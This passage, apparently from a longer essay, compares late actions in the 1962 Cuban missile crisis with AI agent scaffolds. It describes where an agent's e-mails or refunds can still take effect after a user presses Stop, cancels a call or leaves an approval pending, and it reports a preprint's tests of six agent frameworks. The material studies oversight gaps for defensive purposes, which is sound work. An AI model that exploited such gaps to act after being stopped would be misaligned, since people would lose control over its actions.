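Maultsby's flight cannot be used to measure correction lag, because the order to stop came after he had left Soviet airspace. A second U-2 is a better case, because this time the order named the routine and came while it was running. Soon after calling Kennedy, McNamara learned that this plane was on its way to the Pole along the same route. He ordered its immediate recall, and then the cancellation of all the sampling missions.

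The published accounts do not give the times when the second plane took off, McNamara gave the order, or the pilot turned back. A round trip took nearly eight hours, so the pilot would have turned for home after about four hours even without a recall. Once he turned back, he was carrying out the new order, even though he was still in the air. He therefore can't have flown outward for much more than four hours after McNamara's order, and the time was probably shorter.

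The delay is much longer when measured from the evening of October 22, when Kennedy announced the blockade. From then on he was plainly trying to avoid an accidental clash, yet the sampling flights continued for almost five days. Both figures are correct, but only the shorter one measures how well the Air Force responded to an order, because for most of the five days it had no order to respond to.

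The second plane is also the strongest sign that nobody was defying the White House, because the sampling program stopped when McNamara ordered it to. But launching the plane at all is hard to excuse. Dobbs says that it left "despite all that was happening in the Soviet skies", which suggests that the unit sent it after losing the first one. If so, the unit had one procedure for searching for a missing plane and another for launching the next, and the search did not interrupt the launch.

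### Missiles launched on schedule

The political scientist Scott Sagan found a similar case while researching *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his study of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. When the alert level went to DEFCON 3, an Atlas intercontinental missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test that the Air Force had scheduled for later that week. Crews put nuclear warheads on the nine missiles around it but left the unarmed test vehicle on this one. At 4 a.m. on October 26, they launched the test missile over the Pacific without further orders from political leaders in Washington.

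Michael Krepon, who reproduced Sagan's account in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), wondered whether the base commander had failed to connect the launch with the crisis or had wanted to send the Kremlin a message. Sagan told Bowlus, in *How Vandenberg Became a ‘One-Stop Shop for Peace Activists’*, that he thinks it was "mindlessness" and not provocation. His explanation is more convincing, because the crew fired the scheduled missile in the week it was due, and habit is enough to explain that. A provocation also has to attract attention, and the Air Force described the launch in a terse announcement as "routine training". The *Eureka Humboldt Standard* in northern California reported the launch the next day, but no one has shown that Kennedy could have learned about it by then.

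SAC later said that it had cancelled its training exercises during the crisis, which calls that description into question. If it did, an order to stop existed, and the crew at Vandenberg did not understand it to include a test that was already scheduled. The test would then be an even clearer example than the sampling flights of a procedure that orders did not cover. But SAC made the claim while congratulating itself on a complete success, and neither Sagan nor Bowlus gives the wording of any such order.

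A Thor-Delta rocket carrying a satellite was due to launch from Cape Canaveral, Florida, on October 24. U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, objected that the rocket would head toward the Soviet Union during "one of the most sensitive periods in the present situation". The Pentagon postponed the launch without resistance. The sampling flights and the Atlas test would probably have been just as easy to stop if Johnson or a similar official had known about them.

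The Thor-Delta flew on October 27, the same day as Maultsby's flight and probably the tensest day of the crisis. Journals kept by the military aides to McNamara and his deputy show that a new launch date was under discussion on October 25, so people in the Pentagon knew the launch was coming, and it was not a procedure that their orders had missed. But the postponement only moved the launch to another date instead of tying it to the end of the crisis, and the new date turned out to be worse than the old one.

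Both countries also kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere throughout October. These tests fit the pattern less well because the leaders of both countries knew their test programs were under way. They may have thought a sudden halt would look weak, or they may never have discussed it. The Soviet tests helped keep Maultsby's unit busy, since it would have had less dust to collect if Moscow had stopped them.

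### Why careful leaders were not enough

Sagan used these episodes to compare two theories about dangerous technology. High reliability theory grew out of studies of organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers, which do risky work every day with very few disasters. Its supporters attribute this record to backup systems, well-trained and disciplined people, leaders who put safety first, and a habit of learning from mistakes. They believe an organization can make a hazardous system safe if it works hard enough.

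The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accidents theory, arguing that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one event leads quickly to the next, with little time to step in. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

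The events of October 27 fit Perrow's description well. The dust-collecting program and the alert program were unrelated until a pilot lost his way. Within about two hours, a dust-collecting flight had taken an American plane over Siberia, and the planes that went to meet it were carrying nuclear missiles because of the alert. Better discipline would not have helped much, because the technicians at Galena, the crew at Vandenberg and the pilots at Eielson were all following their procedures. SAC boasted that its controls prevented any individual at Vandenberg from launching a missile "accidentally or irresponsibly". That may well have been true, but the controls did not prevent a crew from launching a missile on schedule.

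The episodes are also evidence that cautious leaders cannot make such a system safe. Kennedy and McNamara were about as worried about an accidental war as leaders can be, and McNamara was sleeping at the Pentagon. But they could stop only what they knew about, and the system was too large for them to know about everything in it. Burr notes that by October 24, SAC alone had 1,436 bombers and 145 missiles ready for use, with about 2,900 nuclear weapons.

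Sagan was especially doubtful that such organizations learn from their mistakes, because those who could report a near miss often have reasons to play it down. The official history of Maultsby's unit calls his flight "100 per cent successful". Nobody investigated the Vandenberg launch or took responsibility for it. The Air Force may have learned from 1962 eventually, but the evidence comes about fifty years later. It delayed missile tests at Vandenberg during periods of tension with North Korea in 2013 and Russia in 2022, for fear that someone might mistake them for an attack. Sagan called the 2022 delay prudent.

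### Did the safeguards hold?

One can also read the same events as a success. No one fired a nuclear weapon, the MiGs never reached Maultsby, and the F-102 pilots brought him home without a fight. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, explains that designers build nuclear weapons systems so that several things would have to go wrong before an accidental launch or explosion. It adds that in most past incidents only one or two did, so many of those incidents posed no serious risk by themselves. On this view, people who describe Maultsby's flight as a narrow escape overlook the safeguards that worked.

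The organization also found, however, that such failures were routine and that each one leaves fewer safeguards in place, which weakens its reassurance. Suppose three safeguards stand between a mistake and a disaster, and each fails one time in a hundred. If they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a million. If a routine has already removed one, as the alert procedure did when it left the F-102 pilots with no conventional weapons, the other two will fail together one time in ten thousand. In a crisis, the remaining safeguards may not be independent, because the same exhaustion and the same alert weaken all of them at once.

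The Air Force had designed one of the safeguards that worked, the F-102 pilots' training. But safety also depended on two things it had not designed, the maximum altitude of the MiGs and Khrushchev's willingness to believe that the intruder was harmless. Khrushchev's patience was a weak safeguard for the United States to depend on. He told Kennedy the next day that his side could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step".

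One crisis can't settle which theory is right. If the events of that Saturday had a 5 percent chance of leading to war, war would still have been avoided nineteen times out of twenty, and some people would have concluded that the safeguards were sound. Normal accidents theory has a similar weakness, since its supporters can treat every near miss as a disaster that almost happened. But the smaller claim about procedures doesn't depend on how close war was. Johnson's objection was enough to postpone a rocket launch and McNamara's order was enough to turn back a plane, but the Atlas launch went ahead because nobody who might have objected knew it was scheduled.

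## Orders that met a running procedure: the blockade, submarines, sabotage teams and Jupiter missiles

The White House did not know that the sampling flights and the Atlas test were going ahead, but it knew a great deal about the blockade and the American missiles in Turkey. In several well-known stories of the crisis, some of which Allison used as evidence, Kennedy orders a change to operations like these and the change isn't made. If they are true, these stories are better evidence than Maultsby's flight, because they show a procedure continuing after an order to change it. Historians have since looked into what the leaders actually ordered, and in the two most famous cases the leaders probably gave no such order.

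### The blockade line

On October 23, the day before the blockade took effect, the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, told Kennedy that the Navy planned to stop Soviet ships too far from Cuba. Letting them come closer, he argued, would give Khrushchev more time to turn them around. In the accounts that Allison read, Kennedy agreed at once, telephoned McNamara and had the blockade line moved closer to Cuba despite emotional protests from the Navy.

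Allison checked this against what the ships did. On the morning of October 26 the Navy boarded its first ship, the Lebanese freighter *Marucla*, 180 miles northeast of Nassau. The Navy had been trailing it since about 10:30 the night before, and from this Allison estimated that the destroyer that boarded it had been stationed on the Navy's original line, 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba. He concluded that the Navy had never moved the line, and that its resistance had probably forced Kennedy to let one or more Soviet ships through. The Soviet tanker *Vinnitsa* had reached Havana the same day, and a crowd on the dock celebrated it for running the blockade.

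If Allison was right, this is a nearly perfect example of an organization not following an order it received. Dan Caldwell checked the evidence in a 1978 research note using the positions of eleven American ships, though only five of them had stations on the line. Bouchard also used the Navy's operation orders and the CIA's daily reports in his 1988 dissertation, *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, the basis for his 1991 book *Command in Crisis*. He found that Allison was right about the line. Twelve destroyers took up stations 500 nautical miles from Cuba on October 24, beyond the range of Cuban aircraft, and the line stayed there until October 30, when the Navy moved it to about 280 miles.

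Bouchard, however, rejects the idea that the Navy defied the president. The *Vinnitsa* had not run the blockade, because it was already well inside the line when the blockade began. The Navy also could not have kept the line's position secret, because the White House plotted the ships on its own charts and McNamara visited Flag Plot, the Navy's command room in the Pentagon, at least once a day. If he and Kennedy had ordered the Navy to move the line, they would soon have seen that it had not moved.

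Kennedy's own words are less certain. The story that he ordered the line moved comes partly from his brother Robert's memoir, which describes it moving from 800 miles to 500, although the Navy never set up a line at 800 miles. Bouchard thinks Kennedy probably asked McNamara to delay the first boardings and suggested moving the line as one way to do it. McNamara then consulted Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy. They kept the line where it was, but the Navy would not board any ship until that ship reached the line, and Kennedy approved. The Navy had been ready to meet Soviet ships beyond the line, so the plan gave Khrushchev some of the extra time Kennedy wanted him to have. It also kept the American ships away from Cuban planes.

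Bouchard's account is a reconstruction, and part of it conflicts with what Anderson told him. Anderson said he had not tried to persuade anyone to keep the line at 500 miles, but in Bouchard's account he recommended keeping it there. Many of the other witnesses were naval officers looking back after twenty-five years, and few of them would have been eager to say that the Navy had disobeyed the president. But the position of the ships doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Kennedy could see on his charts that the line was at 500 miles, and it stayed there for six days. If he suggested moving it, heard an objection and dropped the idea, nobody disobeyed him.

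### Stopping the boardings

The blockade also included an order to stop that worked. Kennedy had approved the first boardings in advance, to begin when the blockade took effect at 10 a.m. on October 24. The aircraft carrier *Essex* was to board the *Gagarin*, which the Navy suspected of carrying arms. The cruiser *Newport News* was to meet the *Poltava*, whose hatches were large enough for missiles.

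At about ten, Kennedy heard that the Soviet ships seemed to have stopped. He ordered the Navy not to board any of them for at least an hour while officials found out more. Once they had confirmed the report, the fleet was ordered to follow the ships but not board them.

The Navy obeyed, but the order was not much of a test. The *Gagarin* and the *Poltava* never reached the line because Moscow had already ordered its arms ships home. According to a CIA report quoted by Bouchard, they had turned around at about noon the day before. Moscow had radio links to its merchant fleet, and the American admiral in charge of the Atlantic Fleet was impressed by how fast Moscow's orders got through. If the ships had kept coming, American sailors might have started boarding the *Gagarin* before Kennedy's order reached the *Essex*.

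From midday on, commanders needed White House approval for each boarding. This was a bigger change than moving the line would have been. In the morning, boardings on the approved list would go ahead unless Kennedy stopped them, so a delayed message could have led to a boarding he no longer wanted. After midday, a delay in sending his approval would leave the ship unboarded.

### The quarrel in Flag Plot

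That evening McNamara went to Flag Plot to ask how the Navy would carry out its first interception. In Allison's version, he asked whether there were Russian-speaking officers on board and what Anderson would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. Anderson waved the Manual of Navy Regulations in McNamara's face and shouted, "It's all in there." McNamara replied that he didn't give a damn what John Paul Jones, the naval hero of the American Revolution, would have done. Anderson suggested that McNamara go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade.

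Bouchard thinks the scene reveals little about how organizations carry out orders, though it looks like an organization defending its routines against the man in charge of it. He thinks the two men quarreled mainly because each felt the other was treating him with contempt. He points out that the Navy Regulations contained no guidance on blockades, so the book was presumably *Law of Naval Warfare*, which explained how to visit and search a ship. The Navy had also adapted that procedure to the situation by leaving out a part that applied only in wartime.

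McNamara's question about Russian speakers was a good one, and Bouchard may be dismissing it too quickly. The Atlantic command had tried to put an interpreter on every ship, but Bouchard's own evidence suggests that it had only seven for the nineteen ships that might have had to board a Soviet vessel on the first day. Even with a manual that covered every step of a search, an officer without an interpreter might not have been able to make a Russian captain understand him.

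But the two men disagreed about who should supervise the procedure. Neither was trying to stop it, so the quarrel has nothing to do with late actions. When the Navy boarded the *Marucla* two days later, on Kennedy's decision, the boarding party followed the manual. The Pentagon and the White House could listen by radio and did not interrupt.

### Signals for submarines

Allison also thought that the Navy had gone after Soviet submarines without telling the president or his advisers. He wrote that American destroyers had encountered the submarines while following standard Navy procedure, and that McNamara found out only during his visit to Flag Plot. If Allison was right, the leaders were as unaware of these encounters as they were of the flights to the Pole.

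Bouchard's chronology contradicts this. On the evening of October 23, Kennedy heard that Soviet submarines were moving toward the Caribbean and told the Navy to give the highest priority to tracking them. The blockade order, based on instructions McNamara had approved, explicitly covered submarines. The Navy did not make its first firm contact until 3:29 the next afternoon. In Flag Plot, McNamara learned that a particular destroyer was following a particular submarine, and he authorized the destroyer to continue.

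McNamara had changed the procedure himself. Under the blockade order, ships were to fire warning shots across the bow of a vessel that would not stop, or take "equivalent warning action" against a submarine, but the order didn't define that action. The Navy had no standard way of telling a Soviet submarine to surface, and McNamara worried that without one, somebody might use a weapon. On the evening of October 23 he took the problem to Anderson's deputy, Vice Admiral Griffin. Griffin and the Atlantic Fleet staff devised a signal, McNamara approved it immediately, and the Navy sent it to the fleet five hours before the blockade began.

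A ship or plane would drop four or five small explosive charges near the submarine. It might also send the letters IDKCA, meaning "rise to surface", by sonar. The submarine was then supposed to surface on an easterly course. Planes dropped practice depth charges, which the Navy used in exercises to signal its own submarines. Ships did not normally carry these, so they dropped hand grenades, which contained about as much explosive.

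McNamara described the practice charges to Kennedy on the morning of October 24. On the White House recording of the meeting, he explains that a charge could hit a submarine without damaging it. Kennedy was still uneasy and said he didn't want the first thing they attacked to be a Soviet submarine.

The episode is therefore close to the opposite of what Allison described. The Navy adopted this change overnight, although Model II would predict that it would resist a civilian who wanted to change its routines. Bouchard observes that the signal gave the Navy a tactic it was not normally allowed to use in peacetime, and adds that Model II, properly applied, would therefore predict cooperation. That may be so, but a model that can explain either resistance or cooperation after the fact has little predictive value.

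The leaders seem to have thought less about how the signal would sound from inside a submarine. IDKCA was not in the international code of signals, so a Soviet captain could understand it only if Moscow had explained it to him. The United States published the procedure worldwide on October 25. Bouchard saw some indications that Moscow had passed it on, since at least three submarines surfaced heading east, but he noted that they were already heading east. Soviet submariners later said they had never received the procedure.

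Bouchard considered the signals safe, apart from a remote chance of a charge worsening a weak spot in a hull. But he wrote before Soviet veterans disclosed that each submarine had carried a nuclear torpedo. One of them, B-59, surfaced among American destroyers on the evening of October 27, a few hours after Maultsby landed. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later recalled that the explosions and the heat had exhausted the crew. He said the captain thought war might have broken out and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, then calmed down and decided to surface. Other veterans have doubted this part of his account.

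Historians generally identify B-59 as the submarine that the Navy tracked as contact C-19. Bouchard reports that the officer in charge of the destroyers pursuing C-19, apparently frustrated that it ignored the signals, asked permission to drop full-size depth charges at a distance from it. His superior refused. Neither officer is likely to have known that the submarine was carrying a nuclear torpedo.

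The destroyers were carrying out a procedure that the secretary of defense had approved and the president had heard described. Nobody had ordered the Navy to leave the submarines alone, so this was not lag. But the procedure had effects that neither man foresaw, much as the alert order did when it put nuclear missiles on the F-102s in Alaska. The Navy's patrol planes also switched to live torpedoes during the alert, and Bouchard could not establish whether Kennedy knew. Faster communications would not have helped with any of this. Somebody would have had to ask how a captain who had never heard of the signal would interpret it.

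### A Soviet order that may have arrived late

Any lag in the submarine operations was probably on the Soviet side. The three submarines that the Navy found in the Atlantic between October 24 and 26 were heading away from the Caribbean. Bouchard infers that Moscow had ordered them home, perhaps as early as October 23, when it turned its merchant ships around. Unlike a merchant ship, a submerged submarine has to raise a mast above the surface to receive a radio message, which its captain will be reluctant to do with American planes overhead. Bouchard suggests that the Navy's pursuit may have kept one or two of the submarines from receiving the order promptly.

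That would be a plain case of delivery delay, though unusually the other side caused it. The Americans wanted the submarines to leave, but by hunting them they may have kept the crews from receiving the order to do so. However, Bouchard had only American evidence, and he guessed at the order from the submarines' eastward course. A captain might also have headed east to escape a destroyer.

### Sabotage teams already in Cuba

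Operation Mongoose was a secret American program to overthrow Castro. The National Security Archive's *Kennedy Cuba Operation Mongoose* (2019) describes how it grew after the failure at the Bay of Pigs, with plans for infiltration and sabotage, and how the government wound it down after the missile crisis. A committee of senior officials, the Special Group (Augmented), supervised the program. At its October 4 meeting, according to Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meeting of the Special Group (Augmented) on Operation MONGOOSE*, Robert Kennedy said that "higher authority," almost certainly meaning his brother, wanted more priority for sabotage.

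Less than four weeks later, on October 30, the committee reversed itself and ordered a halt to all Mongoose sabotage, according to janefranklin.info's *What We're Not Supposed to Know about the Missile Crisis*. But the CIA task force that ran the operations remained in place, and nobody withdrew the teams already in Cuba. One of them blew up an industrial target on November 8, nine days after the halt order if these dates are right.

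On the same day, the Navy began inspecting Soviet ships carrying the missiles away from Cuba. Kennedy had offered a promise not to invade as part of the settlement, and an explosion set by American agents could have convinced Castro or Khrushchev that the promise was worthless.

Of all the episodes, this one best fits the popular picture of a procedure that keeps running after leaders have called it off. The team was already in Cuba when the order came, but it had not yet done anything irreversible, so whether it could still be recalled depended on whether anyone could contact it. Similarly, once the messenger has left the shop with the grocery's vouchers, the manager can stop him from posting them only if he has a telephone.

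The classification therefore depends on whether the CIA could reach the team. If it had no way to call the team back, the operation was past recall from the moment the team was out of contact. If it sent a message that arrived after the explosion, the cause was delivery delay. Officials may also have taken a halt to sabotage to mean that they should send no more teams, and not thought of the men already in Cuba. In that case, the sabotage was an uncovered procedure. If the team got the message and went ahead anyway, it either followed the old plan out of habit or refused the order, as men who had risked their lives to get into Cuba might well have done.

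Historians usually cite Raymond Garthoff for the explosion. *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* (Nathan, 1992) describes him as a special assistant for Soviet bloc affairs in 1962 who took an active part in crisis decisions. He was in a good position to learn what Washington had ordered, but not to know what a team in hiding had heard. The sequence of events is reasonably clear, but the reason the explosion went ahead is uncertain. The most natural guess is that the team could no longer be recalled.

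### The Jupiters in Turkey

The Jupiter missiles are the most common example used to show that presidents can't control their governments. In the usual version, Kennedy ordered the missiles out of Turkey well before the crisis, the bureaucracy ignored him, and he was shocked to learn in October 1962 that they were still there, just as Khrushchev was demanding their removal. Two of Kennedy's aides wrote that he had given the order five times. Allison accepted that there had been an order and tried to explain why nobody had carried it out. The revised edition of his book, Allison and Zelikow's *Essence of Decision*, still uses the Jupiters as an example in its chapter on organizational behavior.

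Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, went through newly declassified documents and found no such order. He found that Kennedy's own administration had installed the missiles. Eisenhower had agreed in 1959 to provide fifteen of them, but construction had not begun when Kennedy took office. In March 1961 Kennedy asked a committee to review the plan. In June a State Department official, probably reporting for the committee, advised against canceling it because Khrushchev had just taken a hard line with Kennedy in Vienna and backing out might look weak. The missiles went in, probably that autumn, and became operational in about July 1962.

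Kennedy came to want the Jupiter missiles out of Turkey. According to the memoirs, he raised the matter more than once in 1962, and the Turks objected. The closest document to an order is a memorandum of August 23, 1962, which conveyed his instructions in response to Soviet activity in Cuba. Its first item, assigned to the Defense Department, was "What action can be taken to get Jupiter missiles out of Turkey?" Officials were to review progress with the president about nine days later. One official who remembered that meeting recalled no discussion of the Jupiters. Bernstein found no sign that the department accomplished anything over the next seven weeks.

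That is a poor response to a president's question, but Kennedy had not given an order. McGeorge Bundy, who signed the memorandum, told Bernstein that Kennedy did not order the missiles removed until after the crisis. Kennedy also could not have been surprised in October to find them still there, since they had only just become operational and removing them would have required negotiations with Turkey.

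Bernstein also explains how the story may have arisen. A president says he would like something done but doesn't follow up. When a crisis comes and he is unprepared, he sincerely remembers the wish as an order. His aides believe him, and some of them write memoirs. Scholars of bureaucratic politics accept the memoirs because their theory leads them to expect ignored orders, and then cite this one as evidence for the theory. Bernstein calls this a "dangerous, circular process". The story of disobedience over the blockade line may have arisen in much the same way, and Robert Kennedy's memoir helped spread both stories.

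Many of the files were still secret in 1980, so an earlier order could have turned up later. But events after the crisis also support Bernstein. Once Kennedy had promised the Soviets that the missiles would go and had given a real order, they were out of Turkey by April 1963. The bureaucracy could remove Jupiters when a president insisted. Before that order, the missiles stayed because Kennedy had not decided that removing them was worth a quarrel with an ally.

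### Orders to start something

Two other episodes concern orders to begin something new. One is the ten-day delay before the U-2 flight of October 14 that found the missiles. In Allison's account, two disputes lay behind the delay. First, the State Department pressed for a less risky method, such as drones, while the Defense Department argued that a uniformed officer should fly the plane instead of a CIA pilot because the risk of losing it had grown. The second dispute followed the apparent engine failure on October 9, which some intelligence officials believed had happened to an Air Force pilot in an Air Force U-2. After that dispute, Air Force pilots trained to fly the CIA's U-2s, which were better at avoiding Soviet missiles.

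The ten-day delay doesn't count as correction lag, because nobody was continuing an activity that the committee had told them to stop. The people concerned heard the decision at once and argued about how to carry it out. The revised *Essence of Decision* also uses the detection of the missiles as an example of organizational behavior. It is a better example than the Jupiters, because there was an actual decision and a dispute over whose job it was. The dispute accounts for only part of the delay, and bad weather for some of the rest.

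Starting late and stopping late can be equally dangerous, but they call for different remedies. A flight cannot start until a plane, a trained pilot and permission are all in place, while stopping one already in the air only requires reaching the pilot. Deciding in advance which service will fly reconnaissance missions would get a government its photographs sooner, but it would not help it recall a plane that should not have taken off.

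In the other episode, American fighters and bombers were parked in Florida, within easy reach of Cuban planes. Kennedy reportedly ordered the Air Force to spread them out, and photographs later showed them still parked close together. The story is hard to assess without knowing how the order was worded or how long afterward the photographs were taken. Moving aircraft to other airfields takes time, because they need fuel, mechanics and weapons there. The Air Force was also preparing to attack Cuba, which gave it a reason to keep as many planes as possible at the nearest fields. It may therefore have had two conflicting orders and left the planes together because it was following the one to prepare for an attack.

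### The episodes compared

Of these cases, only the November 8 sabotage involved a definite order to stop that was followed by the kind of action it prohibited, and the evidence for that order is fairly good.

| Episode | Order given? | Reason for the late action | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the blockade line closer, October 23 | Probably only a suggestion, which Kennedy dropped | No late action | Strong on where the line was; moderate on what Kennedy said |
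| Halting the boardings, October 24 | Yes | No late action; the Navy obeyed | Strong, but the Soviet ships had already turned back |
| Explosive signals to submarines, from October 24 | No order to stop; McNamara approved the signals | No late action; an approved procedure had effects that leaders did not foresee | Strong on the approval; disputed on what happened inside B-59 |
| Recall of Soviet submarines, about October 23–25 | Possibly | Delivery delay, if Moscow did recall them | Weak; inferred from the submarines' courses |
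| Aircraft parked close together in Florida | Reportedly, to disperse them | Unknown; possibly a conflicting order | Weak |
| Sabotage in Cuba, November 8 | Yes, on October 30 | Probably past recall; delivery delay or an uncovered procedure is also possible | Moderate on the sequence; weak on the reason |
| Jupiter missiles in Turkey | Probably not before the crisis; Kennedy asked what could be done | No late action | Fairly strong, though many files were still secret in 1980 |
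| U-2 flight over western Cuba, October 4–14 | Yes, to start | No late action; a delay in starting, from a dispute, an apparent engine failure and weather | Strong on the dates; disputed on how much each cause mattered |

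## Why an agent's tool calls can take effect after it is stopped

The explosion in Cuba on November 8 is hard to classify because the evidence does not show whether the halt order reached the sabotage team. This kind of question is easier to answer for agent systems, because their logs can record when the user pressed Stop, when the signal reached the scaffold and when each e-mail went out.

The most important moment is the *commit point*, after which a tool can no longer withdraw an action's outside effect. *Stop Means Stop* places an e-mail's commit point at the handover for delivery. Until then, a stop can still prevent the e-mail, even if the model has requested it and the scaffold has started the tool. But some part of the system must check for a stop after the user clicks stop and before the commit point.

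### Where a stop can arrive

Suppose the grocery's manager asks an agent to e-mail six regular customers about half-price oat milk, then changes her mind and presses Stop. Whether any e-mails still go out depends on what the scaffold is doing at that moment.

If the model is still writing its reply, there are no e-mails to send yet, and the scaffold can discard the reply. But some scaffolds save time by starting a tool call before the reply is finished. A command started this way can keep running after the scaffold has discarded the reply that requested it, and the model then has no record of the command. Joshi would allow early starts only for calls that read data without changing anything.

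Once the reply is complete, the scaffold holds six requests that it has not yet carried out. It can easily drop them if it checks for a stop before starting them. Some scaffolds check once per step, which adds little overhead, but every call in the step can then go ahead after the user has pressed Stop. Joshi recommends checking before every tool start and before every new request to the model. A stop also needs to close any approval question on the screen, because otherwise somebody who clicks Allow a minute later will still start the call.

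Even the stricter check leaves a gap of perhaps a few milliseconds between the check and the start of the tool call. Such gaps are hard to test for. Joshi suggests repeating the delicate tests thirty times and numbering events in order, since two events can have the same timestamp. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten runs, and Joshi could not find the reason.

During a tool call, the scaffold has usually handed the work to another program, which can keep running after the scaffold stops waiting for it. This is how Joshi's interrupted command ran to the end after the scaffold had reported it aborted. Timeouts in the same scaffold had the same fault. After the scaffold reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, the command kept running until it finished, holding up the turn for 45 seconds. To stop a command, the scaffold has to end its process and any other processes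 it has started. This loses any half-finished work and cannot recall an e-mail that has already been sent.

A stop can also arrive while the scaffold is waiting to retry a failed request to the model. The agent seems idle during this wait, so the user may assume it has already stopped, but a badly written scaffold can treat the stop as another failure and retry the request. Retries can multiply when separate parts of a scaffold each make their own. Joshi's scaffold makes up to three attempts in each of six rounds, so one failure can lead to eighteen requests, and a reply to any of them may contain new tool calls.

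Retrying a tool call is riskier than retrying a request to the model. If the first attempt sent the e-mail and only the confirmation was lost, the second attempt sends it again. Joshi's remedy, designed for crashes, is to record each call that could change something before running it. If the scaffold later finds a call with no result, it tells the model that the outcome is unknown and to check before repeating the call.

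### Counting the late e-mails

An example with invented numbers shows how these delays combine. A step begins at second 0, and the model spends four seconds writing a reply that requests all six e-mails. The scaffold sends them in pairs, starting one pair at each of seconds 4, 6 and 8, and each e-mail leaves one second after its call starts. The next step begins at second 10. The manager presses Stop on her phone at second 4.5, and the signal takes two seconds to reach the scaffold.

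Without a stop, the pairs of e-mails would go out at seconds 5, 7 and 9, so all six e-mails are potential late actions. A scaffold that checks for a stop only at the beginning of each step will not check again until second 10, so all six go out. A scaffold that checks before every tool start has the signal by second 6.5 and never starts the third pair, but the second pair is already running and goes out at second 7. If the scaffold can also interrupt running calls, it stops the second pair half a second before it would go out.

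| How the scaffold sends the e-mails | When it acts on a stop | Late e-mails | Correction lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pairs | Once per step | 6 | 4.5 seconds |
| In pairs | Before every tool start | 4 | 2.5 seconds |
| In pairs | Before every tool start, and by interrupting running calls | 2 | 0.5 seconds |
| One at a time, every two seconds | Before every tool start | 2 | 2.5 seconds |
| All six at once | Before every tool start | 6 | 0.5 seconds |

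For a scaffold that can't interrupt running calls, the count is a simple product:

late actions = calls per batch × batches that started before the scaffold acted on the stop and had not yet taken effect when the user pressed it

Sending everything at once gives one of the shortest lags in the table and one of the highest counts, so the correction lag alone is a poor measure of the damage. The timing of the click also matters. If the manager had pressed Stop at second 1, the signal would have arrived at second 3, before any call started. A check before every tool start would have prevented all six e-mails, while a check once per step would still have let all six through.

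The e-mails are also late for different reasons. In a scaffold that can't interrupt running calls, the first pair could no longer be stopped when the manager pressed Stop. The second pair went out because of delivery delay, since a faster signal would have arrived before it started. The third pair goes out only if the scaffold checks for the signal once per step. This is also delivery delay, because the signal has arrived but the scaffold hasn't read it yet, like the manager's letter in the wholesaler's shared inbox.

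### Six frameworks tested without a model

The most detailed measurements of these failures come from *Stop Means Stop*, a July 2026 preprint by a single author, Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher in London. Khan proposes four conditions that a stop should meet:

1. After a run pauses for approval, no action that needs approval takes effect until a person decides.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
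3. After a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. Once the user has seen a run end by cancellation or timeout, none of its actions takes effect.

The frameworks' developers have not formally promised any of this. Khan argues that users reasonably expect it from words such as "approve" and "cancel", and notes that the documentation of LangGraph, one of the frameworks, describes its approval feature as pausing "graph execution", meaning the whole workflow. Someone who requires approval for refunds expects the refund to wait. Khan does not ask that a pause in one branch also freeze the others, which a developer could say was never intended.

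Khan tested six frameworks with programs that contain no model, so none of the failures can come from a model that reads a halt and continues anyway. Each program is about the smallest that could show one particular failure. A plain function stands in for the tool and adds a line to a log at its commit point. Khan decided before each run what would count as a failure, then repeated every test in at least three computing environments and got the same results. These tests show that a failure is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens in use.

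| Framework | Action beside a paused approval | Cancelled call | Work repeated on resuming | Timed-out call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Takes effect | Takes effect if on a worker thread | Yes | Takes effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Takes effect | Takes effect if on a worker thread | No | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Takes effect | Takes effect if on a worker thread | No | Takes effect |
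| OpenAI Agents SDK | Takes effect | Takes effect if on a worker thread | No | No late effect; rejects timeouts it can't enforce |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Takes effect if on a worker thread | Not tested | Takes effect before the timeout error appears |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Takes effect | Takes effect | Yes | Takes effect |

### The action beside a paused approval

An agent can work on several branches of a task at once. Suppose one branch pauses to ask a manager whether to issue a refund, while another is about to e-mail the customer that the refund is on its way. In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, the pause stops only the branch that asked. The e-mail therefore goes out before the manager answers, and if she says no, the customer has already been told to expect the refund.

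The manager can't prevent this by answering faster. In each failing test, the other branch acted before the framework returned control to anything that could deliver her decision. Khan also ran a version in which the tool sent a real web request to a local server, and the request arrived about half a second before the scripted rejection.

To find out which actions get through, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph. Each had three to eight parts, with one approval and up to three actions placed at random. In each step, LangGraph runs every branch that is ready and waits for them all to finish before starting the next step. All 577 actions in the same step as the pause for approval took effect during the pause. The 331 actions due in later steps on parallel branches all waited, as did the 363 that came after the approval on its own branch.

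The pause therefore stops actions only from the next step onward. In the terms used for the missile crisis, the action running in parallel with the approval is an uncovered procedure, because the pause applied only to the approval's branch. Unlike the sampling flights, this action ends by itself when the step ends. Khan ran the random workflows only in LangGraph, so the pause may take effect at a different point in the other frameworks.

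### Cancelled and timed-out calls that still land

In all five Python frameworks, a cancelled tool call could still take effect if it was running on a worker thread. Frameworks use threads, which run alongside the rest of the program, so that a slow tool doesn't hold everything else up. When the user cancels, the framework stops waiting for the thread and reports that the run is over, but the thread keeps running and sends the e-mail.

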